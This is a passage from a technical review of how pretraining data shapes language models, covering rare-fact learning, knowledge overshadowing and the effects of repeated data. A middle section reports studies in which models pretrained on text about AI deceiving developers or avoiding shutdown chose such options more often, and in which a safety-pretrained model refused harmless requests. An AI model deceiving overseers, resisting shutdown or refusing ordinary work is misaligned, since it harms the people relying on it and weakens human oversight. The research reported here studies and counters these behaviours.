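Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited capacity of the weights. Suppose that biographies make up a share r of the training text and that each fact accounts for a fraction p of what the biographies ask the model to predict. Using one more bit of capacity for these facts lowers the average loss by r × p. Using it for web text lowers the loss by (1 − r) × s, where s is the improvement in web prediction that one more bit would bring. A model that makes the best use of its capacity learns the facts only if

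r × p > (1 − r) × s

Below this threshold, each bit of the model's capacity is more useful for learning something other than the fact, however long training lasts. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so s is smaller and rarer facts become worth storing. Based on how web loss falls with model size, the theory predicts that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 19 times as rare. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the factor was about 14.

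The formula also suggests the odd remedy of removing some of the facts. Removing half of the people while keeping biographies at the same share of the mixture doubles p for those who remain. With the 410-million-parameter model, this raised accuracy from near zero to 37%. When 62.5% of the people were kept, each was still too rare, and accuracy was near zero.

A gentler option is to state the same facts in fewer words. Gu and colleagues added short lines with a name, birth date and occupation to a set of real Wikipedia biographies, again without increasing the set's share of the mixture. When the added lines were 30% as long as the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. Fact sheets worked poorly in the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, but those models saw only the sheets, whereas here the short lines supplemented ordinary prose.

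Such sharp thresholds depend on the facts being equally common and equally hard. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so they would cross their thresholds at different points, which could produce the gradual rise that Kandpal and colleagues found. Gu and colleagues have only correlational evidence for real facts, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. That evidence does show that larger models answer reliably about less popular subjects.

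### How common associations displace rare ones

A common fact can displace a rarer one in a model's answer, even when the model has learned the rarer one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model's answer fits the dominant conditions in a question but ignores another. This can happen even if every statement in the training data is true.

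In a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen chat model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. A model can make this error even if its training text contains no false sentences about Bengio. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 sentences name Bengio as a famous machine learning researcher and four name somebody else as a famous African one. A model that takes full account of the word "African" will give the name from the four sentences, but one that ignores the word will base its prediction on all 104 and give Bengio a probability of 100/104, or 96%.

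To measure the effect of the imbalance, the team trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. Each common statement shared most of its tokens with a rare one but had a different answer, and the ratio of common to rare statements ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. The error rate was how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer to the common prompt. It rose with the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 raised it about as much as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The team used this trend to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on natural-language facts, with an average relative prediction error of 8%.

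Errors also became more frequent as the shared part of the prompt grew longer relative to the distinctive part. GPT-4o answered 0% when asked how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive, but 50%, the usual answer to the puzzle about a living cat, when the prompt also listed the rest of the apparatus.

Larger models made more of these errors, although they are better at recalling rare facts. A question about a rare fact, such as one about an obscure museum, contains a distinctive name that points to one answer, while prompts in the overshadowing experiments differ from a much more common prompt by only a few tokens. A model that is good at finding general patterns may be more likely to treat those tokens as unimportant.

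The rare association is often still in the weights. Zhang and colleagues developed a decoding method that compares the model's predictions with and without the neglected word and favours tokens that the word makes more likely. Without further training, the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of overshadowed facts from 21.6% to 49.5%.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Over-representation can also affect how a model acts. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model responding as an AI assistant might draw on them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus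 synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning that the AI would act against its developers' intentions by, for example, deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. They had written synthetic documents for about two thirds of the scenarios and none for the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any alignment tuning:

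| Pretraining text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The experimenters chose the training text, so these differences are evidence of cause and effect, although the team could train each model only once. The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. The documents also closely resembled the test, with nearly 3,000 for each matching scenario. When the team instead used fiction with friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse. The models therefore seem to need text about the kind of decision they will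 face, as a favourable theme alone is not enough.

### How much survives later tuning

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same alignment tuning, with about 2 million example conversations followed by training on preferred and rejected responses. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI then chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Tuning also reversed the harm from examples of badly behaved AI when these had been included throughout pretraining. That model ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, perhaps because tuning can more easily correct a behaviour that the model represents clearly. Bad examples added only near the end of pretraining had a lasting effect.

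Good examples also worked when they came late. In a comparison of tuned models, the misaligned share was 13.2% with good examples throughout pretraining and 15.2% with good examples only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. Timing mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), which inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. Models that saw the comments from the start followed those values better, and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, than models that saw them only at the end. The advantage in the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 for one with 3 billion that also had more training data. Late comments were at least as good at protecting against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful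 answers from a model. One plausible reading is that late insertion is enough for behaviour close to the examples, while broader values need more exposure, but the two teams used different texts and tests.

The benefits in both studies depend on what the later tuning contains. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the fine-tuning responses did not express the same values. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used mostly concerned harmful requests from users, so they did little to contradict what the models had read about deception and power-seeking.

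In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of fair rules even when another choice would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) contradicted the documents by favouring profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

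The count-weighted average helps explain this result. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so they gave the model little reason to prefer either. All the examples that did distinguish between the motives favoured profit. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so it had not simply lost what it learned from the documents. An evaluation limited to questions about its principles would not have detected the change.

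The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. When the fine-tuning data demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never been trained on the charter.

### Refusal dialogues in pretraining

Developers can also add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a data set made from web pages that a classifier rated as significantly harmful. A language model rewrote each page as a dialogue in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines it. The method also rewrites harmful topics in an educational form, so the final model's behaviour does not show what the refusals alone contributed.

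That model, SafeLM, tends to refuse harmless requests, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). The model declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and refused to help with an advertisement for nappies because it involved a children's product. These two examples are consistent with refusals in pretraining having taught too broad a rule, but they cannot establish a rate or a cause. To guard against this problem, Minder and colleagues added their comments to equal amounts of harmful and harmless text, and they report that their models largely avoided false refusals.

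## How a small repeated share of the data harms general performance

Experiments show that training on repeated passages usually makes a model worse at predicting new text, although in principle it could memorise them without this harm. When a tenth of the training text consists of copies, held-out loss (the average prediction error on text the model never trained on) can rise by several percent. The rise depends on how many times each document occurs and is largest at an intermediate number of repetitions.

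### How experiments isolate the effect of repetition

On the web, the most heavily copied text is largely menus, notices and other boilerplate, so a model that trains on a lot of it may do badly because of what the text contains. Researchers avoid this problem by picking ordinary documents at random and repeating those. In the usual design, 90% of the training tokens come from documents that the model sees once. The other 10% come from a smaller pool of documents that it sees R times each. If the run has T tokens in total and the pool contains D tokens, then

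R × D = 0.1 × T

Whatever the value of R, the copies take up a tenth of training, and only their concentration changes.

The comparison model is the same size and trains on the same number of tokens, with no repeats. The model with repeats should do slightly worse, because the copies replace a tenth of the new text. If it learned nothing from the copies, it would perform about as well as a model trained on 10% less text. If it performs worse than that, the copies harmed it.

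### The first systematic study

Hernandez and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind in 2022, training each model on 100 billion tokens. One run repeated 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the data, 100 times, and the other 90 billion tokens were unique. The model had 800 million parameters, but its loss was nearly as high as that of a 340-million-parameter model. Training on only the 90 billion unique tokens would have raised its loss far less. The team also found that repeated data could make held-out loss rise midway through training, when it would normally keep falling.

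Damage expressed as a loss of parameters is hard to compare across model sizes, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens. That is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model, and would be 1,250 for a model a tenth of that size. Under a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed computing budget.

### Damage to copying

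Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition harmed the model's ability to copy text from earlier in the same document more than the effect on overall loss would suggest. Repetition also damaged induction heads, the parts of the network that do much of this copying.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. Each head lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* how two heads can work together. Suppose that each name is one token, and that a letter mentions "Marta Oyelaran" and then "Marta" again a page later. A head in an early layer has already added to each token some information about the token before it, so "Oyelaran" includes the information that it followed "Marta". At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer, called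 an induction head, uses that information to find "Oyelaran" and raises its probability as the next token.

The general rule is that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B is likely to follow A again. The rule works for any A and B, including a name that never occurred in training. Researchers can therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes it more probable as the next token.

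Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form early in training, during a short phase in which models abruptly become better at using context. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Disabling the induction heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function vector heads, which represent the task shared by the examples in a prompt.

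A likely reason why repetition harms induction heads is that it lets the model make the same predictions from memory. The first time the model trains on the letter, it can predict the second "Oyelaran" only from the first. By the hundredth copy, it can predict the name from its weights, so the letter no longer trains the general skill. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) offers some theoretical support. In its analysis, the diversity of the training data determines whether a transformer learns an induction head or a shortcut that fails to generalise. But diversity there refers to the distances between related tokens, not the number of copies. It is also unclear whether the damage to induction heads causes the rise in overall loss, as Hernandez and colleagues suggest it might, or is one of several symptoms of it.

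### Measurements across model sizes

In 2026, Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with the amount of training text matched to the size of the model. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages from a deduplicated corpus. The standard run had 20 tokens per parameter. The four smallest models also had runs from a quarter of that length to four times that length. The second-largest had runs of up to twice the standard length, and the largest had only the standard run. For each of the 25 combinations of model size and training length, they varied R from 1 to as high as 20,000 and measured the loss on about 150 million held-out tokens.

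Loss was generally highest at an intermediate value of R. Peak loss was 1.0% to 4.2% above the comparison model's loss, with a median of 3.1%. It was also 0.7% to 2.7% higher than the loss at either end of the range of R, so models partly recovered when the copies became even more concentrated.

Many of the peaks were broad, so the team estimated their positions by fitting a bell curve to the losses on a logarithmic scale of R. Larger models reached their worst point at fewer repeats. For a model with N parameters, the fitted trend is

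R_peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96)

By this formula, the number of repeats that harms performance most falls to about a ninth when a model has ten times as many parameters. The length of training had little effect on this number.

Repeating even a small amount of text many times can harm a model. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, trains on 6.88 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and 10% of those tokens, or 688 million, are repeats. Its loss peaked at an R of about 155, so the repeated pool contained about 4.4 million tokens (688 million / 155). That is about the length of 34 novels and less than 0.07% of the tokens in the run. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a pool of about 49,000 tokens, less than half the length of a novel.

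For a model with 800 million parameters, the formula gives a worst repeat count of about 66. In their earlier study, Hernandez and colleagues found severe damage at 100 repeats, with different data and about six times as many tokens per parameter. The two results agree fairly well, since the peaks in damage are broad.

### Compute-equivalent loss

A rise of 3% in the loss may sound minor, but loss falls so slowly with additional computing that a small rise can undo a lot of training. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore converted each rise into wasted compute. They began by fitting a curve to the losses of the six models that had trained without repeats at the standard length:

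L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and E is the value the loss would approach with unlimited compute. K and γ set the height and steepness of the curve. The fitted values are E = 2.365, K = 664,700 and γ = 0.317.

The curve can also be read in the other direction, to find how much compute a run without repeats would need for a given loss L. Subtracting E and dividing by K gives C^(−γ) = (L − E) / K, and solving for C gives

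C*(L) = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ)

If a run with repeats used C operations to reach the loss L, its compute-equivalent loss is

CEL = 1 − C*(L) / C

A value of 0 means the repeats wasted no compute, and a value of 0.25 means a run without repeats could have reached the same loss with three quarters of the compute.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the 344-million-parameter model used 6 × 344 million × 6.88 billion, or 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations. The curve predicts that without repeats its loss would be 2.93, which is 0.56 above the floor. At the worst repeat count, the loss was about 0.64 above the floor. A run without repeats would need only 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach that loss, or 67% of the compute used, so the compute-equivalent loss is 0.33. If the copies had been useless but harmless, it would have been about 0.10.

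The table gives the results for the standard training length. The worst repeat counts come from the fitted trend.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Worst repeat count | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 1,360 | 0.19 |
| 48 million | 0.96 billion | 980 | 0.19 |
| 63 million | 1.26 billion | 750 | 0.21 |
| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 520 | 0.21 |
| 153 million | 3.06 billion | 320 | 0.26 |
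| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 150 | 0.33 |

The larger models wasted more compute, but their loss did not necessarily rise more. According to the fitted curve, a compute-equivalent loss of 0.19 in the smallest model corresponds to a rise in loss of about 3.5%, while 0.33 in the largest corresponds to 2.6%. The largest model's loss is closer to its floor, where further improvement takes much more compute, so a smaller rise corresponds to more wasted compute.

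These percentages are less certain than the existence of the peak. The curve has three adjustable values and is fitted to only six data points, and an error of 1% in L − E changes the estimated compute by about 3%. The figure of 0.33 changed little when the team left out one point at a time and refitted the curve. The team considers the estimates for small models less reliable because small models lie closer to the floor. But on the fitted curve the largest model is closer, at 0.56 above the floor compared with about 2.4 for the smallest. The headline figure, which is for the largest model, therefore depends most on where the floor is.

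### Why an intermediate number of repeats is worst

The harm depends on how much text the model memorises and how thoroughly. The model soon memorises a tiny pool repeated thousands of times, but storing so little text takes up little of its capacity. Further copies then produce very small gradients and mostly waste computing time. When the model sees a large pool only a few times, it memorises little of each document, and the copies work almost like new text. The harm is greatest between these extremes, where the pool is large enough to take up substantial capacity and is repeated often enough for the model to learn many details that are of no use elsewhere.

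This pattern resembles double descent. According to classical statistics, giving a model more capacity first reduces its error on new data and then increases it, because the model starts to fit accidental features of its training examples. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) showed that the error can fall again once a model has more capacity than it needs to fit its training data exactly.

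*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports the same curve in image classifiers and small translation models. Test error peaked where a model could only just fit its training data. The researchers' explanation is that such a model has effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting even slightly wrong examples distorts its predictions everywhere else. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training can find one where fitting the errors distorts other predictions less. The peak was highest when the researchers deliberately mislabelled some examples, but it also occurred in some cases with correct labels.

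More data can hurt performance because it raises the capacity a model needs to fit the data well. Some of the translation models that Nakkiran and colleagues trained did worse with 18,000 example sentences than with 4,000. Performance also depends on the length of training. In large image classifiers trained with some wrong labels, test error fell, rose and then fell again as training went on.

For a language model trained partly on a repeated pool, the pool takes the place of the training set. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage is greatest when the model can memorise the pool but needs much of its capacity to do so. The most harmful pool sizes that Chudnovsky and colleagues found do not fit this explanation well. At a loss of about 3, a token takes about 4.3 bits to store, so the worst pool for their largest model contains about 19 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter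 that Morris and colleagues measured, this would fill less than 2% of the model's capacity.

Morris and colleagues saw double descent begin once the data set outgrew the model's capacity, but they trained their models on that data set alone. A model that is also learning from new text may have far less capacity left for the pool. That could explain the small pools, but nobody has measured how much capacity such a model has left.

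### The same peak in linear regression

To test whether the peak was specific to transformers, Chudnovsky and colleagues looked for it in linear regression, which has no attention heads or layers. In their setup, each example has p features, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of all of them, with no random error. The regression uses only the first m features, so the part of the answer that depends on the others acts as noise. The training data contains n examples that appear once and d others that appear r times each. The regression fits its weights by minimizing the total squared error.

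As before, Cᵤ and C_d summarise the visible features of the unique and repeated examples. The expected error on new data is

B × [1 + tr((Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹ (Cᵤ + r²C_d) (Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹)]

where tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. B is the variation due to the hidden features, which the learner can never predict. The second term is the additional error that arises when the learner mistakes chance correlations between visible and hidden features for real patterns.

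A simplified case shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that there are plenty of unique examples and that the repeated ones have little in common with one another. The learner then absorbs roughly a fraction q of the noise in each repeated example, where

q = rm / (n + rm)

The value of q ranges from close to 0, when the copies have had hardly any effect, to close to 1, when the learner has memorised the example. Each repeated example adds about Bq²/m to the error on new data, so the whole pool adds about B × d × q²/m. When copies make up 10% of the training data, n equals 9rd, and the formula for q becomes m / (m + 9d).

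With 900 visible features, a pool of 10 examples gives a q of 0.91. The learner memorises them almost completely, but there are so few that they add only 0.9% of B to the error. A pool of 100 gives a q of 0.5 and adds 2.8% of B. A pool of 1,000 gives a q of 0.09 and adds only about 0.9%, because the learner memorises so little of each example. The approximation is rough for this largest pool because its examples overlap. In this simplified case, the most harmful pool has m/9 examples, so its size grows with the learner's capacity.

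Chudnovsky and colleagues simulated the regression model without these simplifications. The results matched their exact formula, and the worst pool again grew with the number of visible features. The statistics of duplicated examples alone can therefore produce the peak, though this does not prove that they cause it in language models.

In the simplified regression, the size of the worst pool depends only on m, so the worst repeat count rises in proportion to the amount of data. In the language models, the worst repeat count hardly changed with longer training, so the worst pool grew instead. This may be because the regression is solved directly for the best fit, where only the relative weight of the copies matters, while a language model learns in small steps and needs a certain number of exposures to memorise a passage, however long the run is.

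### How far the results apply

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Chudnovsky and colleagues used one model design and one corpus, and trained each model only once per setting, so their evidence comes from the consistency of the pattern across settings. Extending their formula to larger models soon gives absurd results. For 7 billion parameters, the most harmful repeat count is about 8. For around 60 billion it is 1, which would mean that repeating nothing does the most harm. The team reads the formula as a sign that the amount of text a model can memorise grows quickly with its size, not as a prediction for very large models.

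Small experiments may also underestimate the harm. Kazdan and colleagues trained models in the same range of sizes entirely on text drawn at random from limited pools of documents. Even with small pools, the smaller models' loss improved with compute as expected, but the larger models fell increasingly short of the expected improvement. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best share for a small, high-quality source shrank as training runs became longer and repeated it more often, so a share chosen in short runs would be too large for longer ones.

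The controlled experiments used exact copies of whole documents, but real corpora also contain near and semantic duplicates. Semantic duplicates may be a growing problem, because stronger models treat them more like exact copies and larger corpora contain disproportionately many of them. Kazdan and colleagues converted 192 million web documents into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose steadily with sample size up to about 10 million documents, and much faster beyond that. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

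A repeated share of 10% is realistic by at least one measure, since it is close to the share of very frequent lines that Wang and colleagues found in a deduplicated corpus. But some of those lines occurred far more often than others. A single share and a single repeat count cannot represent that variation, so the measured losses do not show how much compute repetition wastes in an actual corpus.

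Repeating a small part of the data can also help. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained models with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Models that saw 600 million different examples once each learned nothing and were right about 3% of the time. Accuracy reached 68% when models saw 2.5 million randomly chosen examples 60 times each and another 450 million once. The repeated examples made up a quarter of training, a larger share than in the language model studies.

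The difference probably comes from what the model can memorise. Every multiplication example follows the same rule, so what a model learns from a repeated example can help with the others. A web page contains names, figures and phrases that occur nowhere else, and memorising them does little to help the model predict other pages.

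## How many repetitions of good data are useful

Developers often deliberately repeat good text in fields such as mathematics, code and medicine, because it is scarce and its share of the mixture shrinks as training runs grow. The shortage is likely to get worse, since web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Gu and colleagues found that a model may learn almost nothing from a source whose share of the mixture is below a threshold.

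Each additional pass over a scarce source raises its share of the training data but also increases the risk of overfitting, in which the model learns the details of particular documents and gets worse at predicting new text of the same kind. The best repeat count is usually considered the one with the lowest held-out loss on that kind of text.

### Repeating a whole corpus

For several years, the usual advice was to stop at about four passes over the data. This advice comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which describes training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, always repeating the entire training set. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

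Further passes helped less and less. The team fitted a formula for D′, the number of new tokens that would be worth as much as R passes over a set of U tokens:

D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))]

By this formula, four passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much and 40 passes 14.9 times, and the limit is 16 times however many passes are made. The formula doesn't allow for extra passes raising the loss, but in models that made 44 passes, the actual loss rose partway through training.

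Muennighoff and colleagues compared repeated text with new text of the same quality, but in practice the alternative to repeating good text is often adding worse text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025, NeurIPS) tested that choice using RefinedWeb, a filtered web corpus, and DCLM-baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier scored highest. For the same total number of tokens, up to ten passes over DCLM-baseline gave better average results on 22 benchmark tasks than one pass over RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger.

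This result depended on a training setting called weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Patterns that training keeps reinforcing survive this pull better than incidental details do. The table shows the average benchmark score (higher is better) of a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens from the stricter set:

| Passes | Default weight decay | Double | Triple |
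|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

At ten passes, doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the drop in score. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, which would mean roughly tripling it for ten passes. Doubling worked better here, so the rule is only a rough starting point.

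A strict filter stops helping when it leaves too little text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed the top 1% of a web corpus by quality, only 26 million tokens, with the unfiltered corpus. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss on high-quality text was 2.80, compared with 2.33 when they used the top 10% instead. If the filtered text made up 10% of the mixture, the model would have seen the smaller set about 115 times.

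Developers can also set a repeat count for each document, as Fang and colleagues did with 7-billion-parameter models. When there were plenty of good documents, using the best ones once each worked about as well as including up to four copies of them. When there were too few good documents to fill the training run, models scored slightly higher if the best documents had up to five copies and the others had fewer than if a fixed selection was repeated about three times.

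### Repeating one domain in a mixture

Most developers repeat only selected sources and fill the rest of the run with new web text, which lets them repeat those sources more times. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures, for example a small amount of German text with unlimited English. The loss on unseen German text was lowest after as many as 15 to 20 passes over the German training text. They attribute this to the English text, which is always new and keeps improving the model even as each further pass over the German text helps less.

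Li and colleagues studied four domains: mathematics, code, Wikipedia and medicine. Each run combined text from one domain with web text that never repeated. The unique domain text made up 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the token budget, and the model trained on it one to seven times. The total stayed fixed at more than 100 tokens per parameter, so each additional pass over the domain text replaced some web text.

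Mathematics did best with about five repeats, or sometimes six. The best count was four to five for code, and three to four for Wikipedia and medical text. To compare settings more precisely, the team fitted a quadratic curve to the losses in each one and took its lowest point as the best count. They then calculated how strongly this count correlated with three other quantities:

| Quantity | Correlation with the best repeat count |
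|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss reached in the domain | −0.944 |
| Model size | 0.400 |
| Unique domain text as a share of the token budget | 0.018 |

Domains with lower loss could therefore take more repetition. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each pass reduces the error from what the learner has not yet learned but increases the error from fitting noise. When the text is less noisy, it takes more passes for the second error to outweigh the first. Mathematical text may be less noisy because its solutions follow general rules, as in the multiplication examples that Charton and Kempe repeated.

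The correlation of −0.944 is less conclusive than it looks, because the settings cluster by domain and there are only four domains. It is good evidence that domains differ, but a developer repeating legal text could not safely use the text's loss to choose the best number of repetitions.

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to that of Muennighoff and colleagues. They fixed the domain's share of the training tokens, so repeated text replaced new text from the same domain. New text was always better, but for mathematics, four passes over a quarter as much text raised the loss only slightly. For Wikipedia, two passes raised it modestly and four raised it much more. Four passes is therefore a reasonable limit for some kinds of text but too many for others. In the mathematics runs, repetition had little effect on the loss for research papers and news articles, so the damage was mostly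 confined to the repeated domain.

Differences in pool size may explain why Li and colleagues found a near-zero correlation with the amount of unique text and Sedova and colleagues did not. In Sedova and colleagues' mixtures with two scarce sources, the best count reached about 30 when the sources were small and stayed below 7 when they were 25 times larger. Li and colleagues never used a pool smaller than 2.5% of the token budget. Sedova and colleagues used one of 50 million German tokens, only about 0.35% of the 14.3 billion tokens on which they trained a 143-million-parameter model. Another pass over such a small pool displaces very little web text, which may be why many more passes were worthwhile.

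### Why studies disagree about model size

Several studies find that larger models tolerate fewer repeats than smaller ones, while Li and colleagues find that larger models do best with slightly more. The results differ because the studies change different things along with model size.

Zhou and colleagues trained every model on about 3.7 billion tokens of new web text and repeated WikiText, which contains about 117 million tokens from good Wikipedia articles. The best repeat count for WikiText was about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters, but only about 5 for models with 757 million and 1.17 billion. Because the token budget was fixed, the smallest model had roughly 125 training tokens per parameter and the largest had about three.

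Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found a similar decline. They used a pool of 100 million tokens that always made up 80% of the mixture, so 16 passes meant 2 billion training tokens for a model of any size. For biomedical text from PubMed, the best number of passes fell from 16 at 80 million parameters to 8 at 520 million. For court decisions, it fell from 24 to 12. Using the smaller model's count for the larger one raised the loss by 0.85 for the biomedical text and 2.49 for the court decisions.

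In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, the number of training tokens and the amount of unique domain text both grew in proportion to the number of parameters. For instance, a pool of one twentieth of the budget, at 100 tokens per parameter, would give every model five unique domain tokens per parameter. In the PubMed experiment, however, this ratio fell from 1.25 for the 80-million-parameter model to 0.19 for the 520-million-parameter one. When a large model is trained on little unique text, it has ample capacity to store the details of that text, with little new material to correct it.

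Li and colleagues also tested models on a fixed amount of training data, and the best number of repetitions then fell with model size, as in the other studies. The same team found both trends, which is strong evidence that the studies disagree because of their token budgets. Larger models overfit sooner on the same data, but this effect disappears, and even reverses slightly, when the amount of data grows with model size.

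A developer's token budget may grow with the model while the supply of medical text stays the same. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the best number of repetitions would still change little over a moderate increase in scale. If a model and its budget both become four times larger, medical text that made up a tenth of the budget becomes a fortieth, and the best number of repetitions was nearly the same for those two shares. For much larger increases, the share would fall outside the range they tested.

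The peak that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured is the number of repetitions that most harms a model's predictions of general text when a very small pool is replayed. This number was always above 100, and it fell even though their training tokens grew in proportion to model size. Li and colleagues looked for the number of repetitions that helps most within the repeated domain. A decline in one of these numbers does not imply a decline in the other.

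### Why mixtures chosen in short runs fail

Developers often try several data mixtures in short training runs and use the best one for the full run. Zhou and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong when one source is scarce. For their 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mixture in a run of 232 million tokens was pure WikiText, which the model saw only twice. In the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, pure WikiText would have meant 32 passes, and the best WikiText share was 15%, or about five passes.

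Their remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the run. If a run of T tokens gives the share h to a source with n tokens, the repeat count is

R = h × T / n

A test run with a sixteenth of the tokens repeats a source as many times as the full run if it also uses a sixteenth of the source's documents. With this adjustment, estimates from short runs were within 10 percentage points of the best share for WikiText and within 15 points for PubMed abstracts. Without it, they were off by 85 and 70 points.

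The team also left the source at full size, found the best mixture at two run lengths and extrapolated from those results. For this model, the extrapolation was slightly closer than the single adjusted run, coming within 9 points for WikiText and 13 for PubMed. However, each mixture they tried used about 19% of the full run's tokens, compared with 6% for the single adjusted run.

Shrinking the source can also leave too little text to learn from. The 30-million-parameter model needed about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText is only about 7 million tokens. For this model, the short run missed the best share by 55 points with the adjustment and 25 points without it.

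### Spacing the repeats

Two runs with the same repeat count can differ in how much other text separates the repeats. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, propose choosing this interval according to how quickly the model forgets. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeats, then compared its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on unseen text. Loss was lower on the text the model had seen. This difference was largest about 150 million tokens after the model saw the text, and had mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion tokens. The pattern was the same early and late in training.

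If a model still remembers a passage when it sees it again, it can learn little from it except its exact details. Zuo and colleagues call the interval after which reuse becomes safe the memorisation window. To test the idea, they trained models of the same size on 800 million tokens of mathematics problems, repeated in a fixed order with some web text in each cycle. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes when a full cycle was 0.85 billion tokens long, about 125 passes when it was 0.95 billion, and about 175 when it was 1.6 billion. Doubling the cycle to 3.2 billion tokens brought no clear benefit.

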